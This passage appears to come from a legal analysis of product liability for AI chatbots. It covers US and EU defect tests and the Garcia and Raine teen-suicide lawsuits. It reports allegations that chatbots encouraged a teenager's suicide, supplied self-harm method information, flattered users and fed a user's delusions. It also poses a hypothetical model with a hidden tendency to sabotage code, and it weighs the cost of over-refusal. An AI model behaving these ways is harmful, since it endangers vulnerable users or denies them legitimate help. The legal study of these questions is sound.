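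Each jury may also see only one side of the trade-off. One might find a chatbot defective because it told a poisoner how to make a gas, and another because it refused to tell a parent what to do about a child who had swallowed bleach. Both verdicts could be reasonable on the evidence, and the developer would still not know how strict its filter should be. Schreiber's answer in the swimming pool case was to let a judge decide such policy questions first, with evidence about everyone who uses the product. But a judge would have trouble keeping up with AI, because the developer may have replaced both the model and the filter before the case ends.

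## Europe's product liability law and the safety people are entitled to expect

A product can also be legally defective because it is less safe than people expect. The American Law Institute adopted this consumer-expectation test in 1965, in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under a comment to that section, a product is unreasonably dangerous if the danger goes "beyond that which would be contemplated by the ordinary consumer who purchases it", given what the community ordinarily knows about such products. The comment protected sellers of sugar, butter and liquor because ordinary consumers know that these products can ruin their health.

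*Barker v. Lull Engineering* kept the test as a minimum standard in California but left open which products jurors know well enough to judge. In 1982 the state's supreme court ruled that a bus passenger thrown from her seat in a sharp turn needed no expert, only photographs showing where the grab bars were, because most people have ridden a bus. In 1985 a lower court applied the test to a dockboard, a spring-loaded plate that bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck. Several hours after a forklift struck it, the dockboard flew apart and injured a worker. Few jurors had ever used a dockboard, but the court thought they could still tell that one shouldn't fly apart like that.

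Baxter (1994) wrote the Supreme Court of California's opinion in *Soule v. General Motors Corp*. A skidding car had hit Terri Soule's Camaro near the left front wheel. The wheel collapsed and crumpled the floor beneath the pedals, and both her ankles broke. Soule blamed a weak weld and the design of the frame, while General Motors (GM) argued that the collision would have broken her ankles anyway. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find a defect if the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and they awarded her $1.65 million.

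The supreme court held that the judge should not have given that instruction, though the mistake was harmless and Soule kept her award. An ordinary driver has no idea how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision with another car. Jurors may use the expectation test only if a product's users can conclude from everyday experience that the design fell below their minimum assumptions about safety. In such a case, the manufacturer cannot defend the design with expert evidence about its risks and benefits, and no expert may testify about what consumers expect. GM wanted the court to abolish the test, partly because consumers know so little about how safe a complex product could be. The court refused because it thought anyone can recognise some failures, even in a complex product.

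### Blood, hips and pacemakers

European law uses similar words, but its test is the safety that people are *entitled* to expect. Under a 1985 directive, which Britain implemented in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it does not provide that safety. A judge decides what people are entitled to expect, regardless of what anyone actually expected.

Hickinbottom (2016), in *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited*, used a barrister's example to illustrate the difference between what people expect and what they are entitled to expect. A patient has a spinal operation with a 1% chance of paralysis. If asked beforehand, the patient would say they did not expect to be paralysed. But if the surgeon properly warned them of the risk, they are not entitled to expect that it won't happen. The distinction can also help the injured person, because people who have got used to a shoddy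 product may still be entitled to expect a better one.

Hickinbottom also quoted the legal scholar Jane Stapleton's objection that this definition is circular, because it doesn't settle how much safety people are entitled to expect. European legislators deliberately left it vague so that judges could adapt it to products as different as bottle tops and medicines, and judges have since interpreted it in very different ways.

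In March 2001 the High Court in London decided the claims of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), Mr Justice Burton held that the public was entitled to expect blood free from infection. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but nobody had warned the public, so the doctors' knowledge did not lower the standard. Burton also held that the usefulness of transfusions and the National Blood Authority's inability to avoid the risk were irrelevant. He called an infected bag a "non-standard" product because it differed from what the producer meant to supply.

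Hickinbottom took a different approach fifteen years later. The steel shaft of Anthony Wilkes's artificial hip had broken three years after the operation. Hickinbottom reasoned that no effective medical product is free from risk, so a court must weigh the risks against the potential benefits. It may also consider the cost of a safer design and how easily the manufacturer could have avoided the danger. Bullet-proof glass would make an ordinary car safer, but nobody would call a car defective for lacking it. Hickinbottom thought Burton's category of non-standard products unnecessary, and potentially dangerous if courts applied it rigidly.

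Wilkes lost the case against the manufacturer, DePuy, which had tested similar shafts under heavier loads than the British standard required. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Hickinbottom thought a European safety certificate could be "powerful evidence" that a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. In 2018, claimants lost a case over another DePuy hip because they could not show that it had an abnormal risk of needing replacement, as Henderson Chambers' *Success for Defendant in DePuy Pinnacle Metal on Metal hip litigation* (2018) explains.

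The EU's Court of Justice broadened the meaning of the words in another way in *Boston Scientific* (2015), when it held that a national court could treat every device in a suspect series as defective. According to Michelmores, another law firm, quality checks had found a component that made some pacemakers and implanted defibrillators 17 to 20 times more likely to fail than normal. Surgeons replaced the devices, and German health insurers sued for the cost. Nobody could show that any particular pacemaker had been faulty because, as Courthouse News reports, nobody had tested the patients' original devices before destroying them. If, for example, one in 1,000 normal pacemakers failed early, compared with one in 50 from the suspect series, every pacemaker in the series could be defective in law even though 49 out of 50 worked.

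The court gave reasons specific to medicine. It said the safety these patients are entitled to expect is "particularly high", and referred to the devices' "abnormal potential for damage" (quoted in Sanchez-Graells, *Don't skip a beat*). West (2015), in *Defective Products*, reads the ruling as covering only vulnerable users and products that could do unusually serious harm.

The differences between the products explain some of the differences between the rulings. Most bags of blood carry no infection, so there is an obvious standard for the rest to meet, while every artificial hip will wear out if the patient lives long enough. But these differences don't explain why Burton thought it irrelevant that the blood authority could not have avoided the danger, while Hickinbottom thought the ease of avoiding a danger could matter.

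### A directive that covers software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps the 1985 directive's standard and extends it to software. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May 2026 moved forward by a day. The 1985 directive still governs older products. It is harder to tell which directive applies to a chatbot that launched in 2022 and has run on a dozen models since. Courts will have to decide when an update is large enough to make a new product.

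Developers of AI systems now count as manufacturers. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that it makes no difference whether the software runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud. A company is liable under the directive even if it gives the software away, as long as it does so in the course of business. The exemption for open-source software covers only what people develop or supply outside commercial activity. A hobbyist is therefore exempt, but a company that publishes a model's weights to attract paying customers probably isn't. Another company that substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control and supplies the result also becomes a manufacturer.

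People can recover for death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also recover for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data they never use for work. The law does not cover savings lost by following a chatbot's bad investment advice.

Article 7 defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in the article bear directly on general-purpose AI:

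- *Foreseeable use.* The article refers to reasonably foreseeable use, not intended use, so it should reach some misuse. A company that sells a homework helper can foresee that teenagers will tell it about their despair.
- *Learning after release.* Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features. This clearly covers a chatbot that remembers its users or gains new tools. It is less clear that a model "acquires" an ability it always had and that somebody has only just discovered.
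- *Other products.* A developer must allow for the foreseeable effects of whatever people connect to the model, such as a browser or a bank account.
- *Time.* British judges assessed Wilkes's hip by the safety people were entitled to expect when it first went on sale. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product, the relevant moment is now when that control ends. A developer has control as long as it can supply updates.
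- *Purpose.* If a product exists to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts against it. That could include a filter that a company sells for blocking dangerous answers.

A product is not defective merely because a better one is released, so a developer doesn't admit a defect by releasing a safer model. But the developer may be liable if it withholds an update that its existing product needs to stay safe.

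### Proving a defect in someone else's model

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the new directive makes this easier. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Such rules could include those in the EU AI Act. The court presumes a defect, too, if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use, which is close to the malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan wants American courts to add to negligence law.

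The last presumption could matter most for AI. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the injured person need only show that the defect or causal link is likely. Almost anyone who has to explain why a neural network produced a particular sentence could claim excessive difficulty. But courts in some countries already require little more than likelihood in civil cases, so the presumption will help more in a country like Germany, where the judge must normally be convinced. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

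*Boston Scientific* may be useful for AI even though it concerned pacemakers. Pacemakers from the same series differed, so the patients could not prove a fault in one by showing a fault in another. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so an expert who obtains the right version, with the same settings and system prompt, can measure how often it goes wrong. The developer may have withdrawn that version by the time of the trial, so a claimant may need the court to order access to it.

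### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a company can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence seems to suit AI well, since people keep finding new abilities in models after release.

The defence is narrower in practice than it looks. The blood authority tried it in 2001, arguing that it could not tell which bags carried hepatitis C. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* records that the defence failed because the authority knew that some bags might. A similar argument applies to an AI developer, which knows that its model will sometimes give dangerous medical advice even if it can't predict which question will prompt it. The developer has a better case if nobody had imagined that kind of failure. If knowing that models sometimes do unexpected things were enough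 to defeat the defence, it would never apply to AI, which the legislators presumably didn't intend.

Under negligence law, a company can argue that a test would have cost more than it was worth. The defence in Europe's product liability law depends instead on whether anyone could have discovered the flaw. If a known method would have exposed it, the company probably loses, however much the test would have cost.

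The new directive also extends the defence's time frame to cover the period when the manufacturer controls the product. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, and in June researchers publish a way to detect a hidden tendency to sabotage code. In September the model destroys a user's family photographs. If the developer still runs the model, it probably cannot defend itself by showing that nobody could detect the tendency in January. An open release is harder to classify. The developer can't replace other people's copies, but it can publish a corrected version, and the ability to supply updates counts as control.

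Countries are allowed to differ on this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), a survey of draft and adopted laws, reported in an August 2026 update that nine countries were keeping it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft leaves it out, as its existing law does. A country can also remove the defence for a specific category of product if doing so is justified in the public interest, so a government could abolish it for general-purpose AI alone. That would compensate victims of unforeseeable accidents. It wouldn't help anyone foresee those accidents, though it might persuade developers to release new models more slowly.

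### Member states that are running late

All 27 member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) recorded their progress less than four months before the deadline.

| Stage | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Law adopted | 3 | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
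| First steps only | 7 | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | 5 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since written the directive into national law. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament. Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, while the rest of the United Kingdom keeps the 1987 Act. Directives bind governments, not private companies, so where a country misses the deadline, an injured person may have to sue under its old law. National judges must then interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

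The drafts also differ in ways that the directive may not permit. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which would make the presumption easier to obtain in technically complex cases.

Some European politicians think the new product liability directive leaves too much out. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules, in October 2026 about the gaps this left. One concern is harm that AI systems cause during testing. Under the product liability directive, a developer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the European market nor put it into service there, so an accident in an American laboratory could fall outside the law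 even if it hurt someone in Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over reviving the withdrawn rules.

### What to expect of a system that can do almost anything

It is harder to know what to expect of a general-purpose model than of a kettle, because the model has no fixed use, but a court can consider what the injured person was using it for. Someone who asks about a child's dose of medicine might be entitled to the accuracy of a good reference book, while someone who asks for a murder mystery is not entitled to expect that the story will leave out poison.

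*Soule* helps to sort these cases. Jurors need no expert to decide that a chatbot should not urge a child to commit suicide, and the families suing Character Technologies and OpenAI plead the consumer-expectation test. But people can't judge from everyday experience how often an AI agent can acceptably delete the wrong file on a company's servers. A California court would decide a claim over such an error by weighing risks against benefits. Europe has no second test, so a judge there must still decide what people are entitled to expect, and will probably weigh risks and benefits to do so, as Hickinbottom did.

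Burton's reading would lead to quite different results from Hickinbottom's. Suppose people ask a chatbot about doses 10 million times a year, and one answer in a million seriously injures someone, compared with one in 100,000 from a pharmacist. The chatbot would injure ten people a year, while pharmacists answering the same questions would injure a hundred. On Burton's reading, the ten could well win their claims, because the public is entitled to a correct dose and the developer never meant to supply a wrong one. On Hickinbottom's, they could well lose, because the chatbot is useful and ten times safer than a pharmacist.

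Compensating the ten has some merit, since the developer can spread the cost over all its users. If each injury costs $200,000, the total is $2 million a year, or 20 cents a question. However, that may be more than the developer earns from an answer about medicine. It might then refuse all such questions, and people would go back to asking pharmacists or not ask at all. Ramakrishnan raises this objection to strict liability, and it also applies to Burton's reading.

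Surveys of how often people expect a chatbot to be wrong about medicine could not settle the standard, because European judges do not apply people's actual expectations and California's jurors must rely on their own experience. The answers might also show only that people have become resigned to mistakes. Under the American comment about sugar and butter, a danger that everyone knows about does not make a product defective, so a developer whose chatbot was notorious for inventing doses could benefit from its bad reputation. The European standard guards against this better, provided that judges consider what safety people are entitled to expect rather than what they have come to expect.

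### Warnings, advertising and people who never chose the product

Under article 7, courts consider a product's labelling, instructions and presentation, so a warning can lower the level of safety people are entitled to expect and an advertisement can raise it. But a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A user who clicks to accept all risks can still sue, and the company can use the warning only as evidence of how much safety the user was entitled to expect.

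A general warning shouldn't count for much. The surgeon in Hickinbottom's example told the patient what might go wrong, so the patient could decide whether to go ahead. The warning "This chatbot can make mistakes" applies equally to a film's release date and a lethal dose, so it gives users little help in deciding when to be careful. A developer could not print a specific warning for everything a general-purpose model might get wrong. But a chatbot, unlike the label on a ladder, can give a warning in the same answer as the dangerous information, and courts could reasonably expect developers to make it do so.

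Advertising may matter more. If a company promotes its model as a medical expert available all night, a judge could hold the model to something near that standard, regardless of the small print. The company could avoid this by advertising more modestly, which would itself be a good result.

Bystanders don't see a product's warnings or advertising. The 1965 American comment refers to the consumer who buys the product, and a similar focus on the buyer protected the fertiliser company. The European directive, by contrast, protects any natural person, and Burton applied the expectations of the public at large. Bystanders have a good argument for a higher standard than users, because they did not choose the risk and may get nothing in return. HSE follows the same logic when it sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers.

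Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family must first show that the model was defective. The public may well be entitled to expect that a model will refuse someone who openly asks for help in attacking a hospital. It is harder to argue that the model must see through a competent impostor who claims to be testing the hospital's security. If the family proves a defect, the developer can't reduce the damages by blaming the criminal. The hospital and every company hit by the attack would get nothing under the directive, even if together they lost billions, because only natural persons can claim.

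## Garcia v. Character Technologies and Raine v. OpenAI, where product tests meet chatbots

Two American families have asked courts to treat a chatbot as a defective product after their teenage sons died by suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida in 2024, and Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. Garcia's case settled before anyone decided whether the chatbot was defective, and the Raines' case has not reached trial. Even so, they show what a design defect in a chatbot might look like and how developers defend themselves.

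### What Megan Garcia alleged

Garcia's allegations appear in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case, and at that stage a court must assume that the facts the claimant alleges are true. The allegations were never tested at trial.

Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app where users talk to "Characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. The company's founders had earlier built a chatbot at Google, which declined to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. According to Garcia, the Characters stammer, appear to be typing, and often insist that they are real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over.

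Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Garcia alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, quit a basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and messaged a Character he felt he had fallen in love with, saying he could come home to her right now. The Character urged him to. He died by suicide that day.

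### Whether an app is a product or a service

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Strict product liability applies only to products, so people harmed by a service usually have to prove negligence. Florida follows section 402A of the Second Restatement, which does not define "product" but gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The American Law Institute's later definition covers tangible property distributed commercially, as well as things like electricity that are distributed and used in a similar enough way.

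American courts have generally not counted words and ideas as products. They rejected product claims against the makers of *Dungeons & Dragons* and of a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. They have split over social media. In 2023 a California judge said Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state let families sue over particular functions of several platforms. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the claimant, who blamed the app for distracting the driver rather than for any idea in it.

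In May 2025 the federal court in Garcia's case took the same approach. Garcia complained about sexual conversations and Characters' statements about suicide, which the court classed as content. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave Characters human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent material. The court classed these as design choices. It held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

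This distinction is easy to apply to an age check, which a programmer can add without changing what the chatbot says, but much harder to apply to a chatbot's eagerness to please, which exists only in its words. The court treated human mannerisms as part of the design, but it did not explain how to separate the way a chatbot talks from what it says. It also reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot is possible only because of some choice its developer made, so this reasoning could classify nearly all content as design. Europe's new directive avoids the problem by explicitly covering software.

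The court left open whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Character Technologies compared its Characters to those in video games, which are protected. The court let the company assert its users' right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". It drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion that an algorithm carrying out a person's choice of message may differ from an AI tool that makes the choice itself. If a higher court decides that the output is protected speech, claimants may have to rely on features such as age checks rather than on what the chatbot said.

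Garcia's negligence claim also survived, because the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. The court dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because there had been no physical contact and the conduct was directed at her son rather than her.

The court did not find that the app was defective. In July 2025 it refused to certify an early appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and in January 2026 the parties announced a settlement. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court had not reached the merits and treats the product question as still open. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman had warned that early wins like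 this one might give claimants "false hope." He also correctly predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits.

### What the Raines call the defect

The Raines sued over a general-purpose product, ChatGPT. Their amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, alleges that their son Adam began using it for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it about anxiety and bereavement. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his darkest thoughts, drew him away from his family, gave him information about methods of suicide, and kept talking with him after he described attempts. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16.

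Adam's parents blame OpenAI's decisions rather than a malfunction. They say that ChatGPT used to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April.

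The dates could matter at trial. Elsewhere in the complaint, the Raines say that OpenAI removed the refusal rule in February 2025. If OpenAI instead removed it in May 2024, Adam never used a version with the rule, and his parents cannot attribute the later increase in his use to its removal.

The Raines plead both tests from *Barker*. Under the consumer-expectation test, they say nobody would expect a chatbot to become a child's trusted confidant and then encourage self-harm. They also say nobody would expect safety features to "degrade" during normal use, and that OpenAI admits this happens in long conversations. Under the risk-utility test, they say the danger to teenagers far outweighed any benefit and that OpenAI already had safer designs. The table compares their claims with Garcia's.

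| Alleged defect | Safer design the families point to | Suit |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing to talk about self-harm | The old refusal rule, or ending the conversation automatically | Raine |
| Weak or missing age checks | Confirming users' ages | Both |
| No outside help in a crisis | Alerting parents, or directing the user to a person | Raine |
| Indecent material that users cannot exclude | A way to exclude it and to report problems | Garcia |
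| Flattery, memory and a human manner that encourage dependence | Warnings about dependence | Raine |

*OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (Godoy, 2025) reports that the Raines want a court to order age checks, refusals of questions about self-harm methods, and warnings about dependence. Flattery is the hardest feature to replace. The Raines' design-defect claim identifies no specific alternative to an overly flattering model, and a warning would not change the model. The lack of a specific alternative may not defeat the claim in California, where the manufacturer carries the burden of proof. But in a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, the family would probably need an expert to show that a less flattering version was feasible and would have helped.

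### The price of ending a conversation

The Raines' best evidence of a safer design is that OpenAI had apparently used one. A company can't easily call a refusal rule infeasible if its own product followed that rule for years. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT could automatically end conversations when users asked for copyrighted material. Still, a feasible alternative may have serious disadvantages. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems".

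The number of users affected would depend on how well software can spot a crisis. The Raines allege that OpenAI's detector recognises self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy and flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. But most of the alarms from a detector this accurate can still be false. If one message in 1,000 concerns self-harm, and the detector misclassifies 0.2% of both those messages and the rest, then out of a million messages it will correctly flag 998 and wrongly flag 1,998. Two thirds of its alarms will be false.

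Whether that is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If it only adds a helpline number, false alarms do little harm. If it ends the conversation, many people lose help they wanted, and someone who is suicidal may feel abandoned. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended a response between these two, in which ChatGPT would tell any suicidal user that it is not human and cannot provide the support they need, and would direct them to someone they trust or a crisis line.

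OpenAI could also count flags for each user. At the error rate above, someone who sent 10,000 ordinary messages would collect about 20 false flags, far fewer than 377. Someone writing a novel about suicide might collect hundreds, so a person might have to review the account before anyone alerted the parents. But acting on a pattern of flags seems much easier to justify than ending a conversation after a single one, and a jury could reasonably ask why OpenAI did not have a system that did this.

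### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, calling Adam's death tragic but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes its argument that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, that he had earlier risk factors, and that the company is protected by Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

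The misuse argument looks weak as a defence to the design defect claim. *Barker* covers any reasonably foreseeable use, permitted or not. OpenAI clearly foresaw that suicidal people would use ChatGPT, since its terms prohibited using it for self-harm and it had written instructions for how the model should respond to such users. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, made the related point that OpenAI was blaming Adam for engaging with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

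OpenAI has a stronger argument on causation. A teenager with a history of suicidal thoughts might have died even without ChatGPT. The Raines need to show that the design was a substantial factor in his death, not the only one, but the jury must still imagine what he would have done if the conversation had ended. The complaint quotes Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week who had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide still died. That figure indicates how many people are at risk, but it includes people ChatGPT did not harm and some to whom it may have offered help.

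The 100 referrals do not settle the matter either. If there were only slightly more than 100, at least 250 of the 377 flagged messages got no referral. A chatbot can also recommend a helpline in one sentence and encourage despair in the next. Jurors would need to read the transcripts to decide how much weight to give the referrals.

### No verdict on a general-purpose model

The Raines' case is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy recommended coordinating twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he also paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* records that the Judicial Council, which oversees California's courts, has since ordered the coordination. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of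 a ruling on whether GPT-4o's design was defective.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of the twelve cases. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Better age checks might have protected the two minors but would not have helped the three adults. For adults, the alternative design has to change how the model behaves or when a human intervenes.

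The most comparable verdict came in March 2026, when a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* predicts that the decision will influence thousands of similar cases. The verdict suggests that jurors can judge features meant to hold a user's attention. But those companies run social media platforms, so the jury did not have to decide whether text generated by a chatbot can be a defect.

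Judges have ruled on other matters in the ChatGPT cases. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a similar state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The same month, a state judge issued a temporary order requiring OpenAI to keep one man's account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. The order did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

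Account bans fit a different kind of claim, negligent entrustment, which applies to someone who hands a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it, such as a car to a drunk driver. It is the first claim in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). A court can then consider whether the company should have served this customer without deciding whether the product is safe for everyone else. This resembles Ramakrishnan's example of a useful model in the hands of an obviously unsuitable customer. This approach works only while the developer controls access to the model.

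### When the victim never used the chatbot

OpenAI has made broader arguments in suits over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss three of them. OpenAI argued that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company denies it could have known the gunman's plans or had any obligation to alert people to them. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped plan the attack.

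These arguments use "foreseeable" in two senses. OpenAI probably could not predict that this particular man would kill, which matters if the claim is that it should have warned someone about him. But a company with millions of users in Florida can predict that a few of them will plan violence. That may be enough for a claim about design, which concerns how the model treats such users in general. The claim then depends on what the man revealed in his conversations, because a design that ignores a stated plan to kill is much harder to defend than one that answers an ordinary factual question.

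Google has attacked design claims more directly, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). National Law Review's commentary *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises a similar doubt about outputs that nobody can trace to specific programming. This is a real difficulty if a claimant challenges a single sentence, but less of one if an expert can show by repeated testing, as with the chemistry filter, that the model usually fails to respond to a crisis.

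### Why the states' cases are different

State governments have sued too. In June 2026 Florida brought a case under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and asked the court to end what it called a public nuisance. Florida's complaint in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) alleges that OpenAI told families ChatGPT was safe while minors became addicted to it without parental oversight, and that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13.

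The state can win its deception claim by proving that OpenAI misled consumers, for example with a false advertisement. The court would not have to weigh every use of a general-purpose model or decide how safe a chatbot must be, so the remedy might be a more honest advertisement rather than a safer model. The nuisance claim could go further, because it asks the court to stop the harm itself.

Florida's evidence about advertising could also help injured people in product cases. The state describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, diagnose car problems and write self-care plans, and social media posts that present it as a way to manage one's health. If OpenAI promotes its chatbot for nearly everything, it will have trouble arguing that a conversation about despair is an unforeseeable use.

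Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they also allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their examples go beyond the Raines' and include delusions, dangerous medical advice and violence. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policy. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes similar allegations by Texas about harmful advice and addictiveness to children. California's suit over the break-in at Hugging Face concerns a different kind of danger.

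### What a verdict could define

Product tests can be applied to the Raines' case because the case concerns one behaviour towards one kind of user. Jurors need to decide how a chatbot should respond when a teenager repeatedly says he wants to die, and whether a better response was available without burdening other users too much. These questions resemble the ones juries already answer about seat belts and machine guards.

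A verdict for the Raines would therefore establish very little about the model as a whole. A chatbot could handle every suicidal teenager perfectly and still help a criminal attack a hospital or give bad medical advice. A rule about ending conversations on self-harm would not prevent either. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive.

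Enough verdicts could eventually produce a list of things a chatbot must not do. But the list would grow only after people had been hurt, and mainly where someone could find the transcript and connect it to the harm. It would be least complete for new abilities and for disasters that had not yet happened, which matter most in a safety case for a frontier model.

Even a verdict against OpenAI might not show which feature made the design defective. The Raines allege several defects, and the judge might ask the jurors only whether the design was defective. OpenAI would then not know whether to change its age checks, its refusal rule or the model's personality. The order the Raines want would be more informative than damages, because it would specify what OpenAI must build.

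A trial decision would not bind other courts either. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a tentative ruling, McLaughlin (2023) let a claimant proceed on the allegation that Uber's app was a product, and quoted an appeal court's statement that a written trial ruling "has no precedential value". Only an appeal could resolve the product question for California, and a settlement like Garcia's would leave it open.

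Any appeal would also concern an outdated model, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by April 2026. A ruling that a chatbot must act on repeated signs of a crisis could apply to later models, because it concerns the service built around the model. It would be much harder to apply a ruling that GPT-4o flattered its users too much, since claimants would have to measure the flattery again in each new model.

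## Driverless cars and the standard of the careful and competent driver

A driverless car's safety is easier to judge than a chatbot's because it can be compared with that of human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses that comparison to define how safe the car must be. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely", which means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", which means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The transport secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles that explains how to judge safety. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

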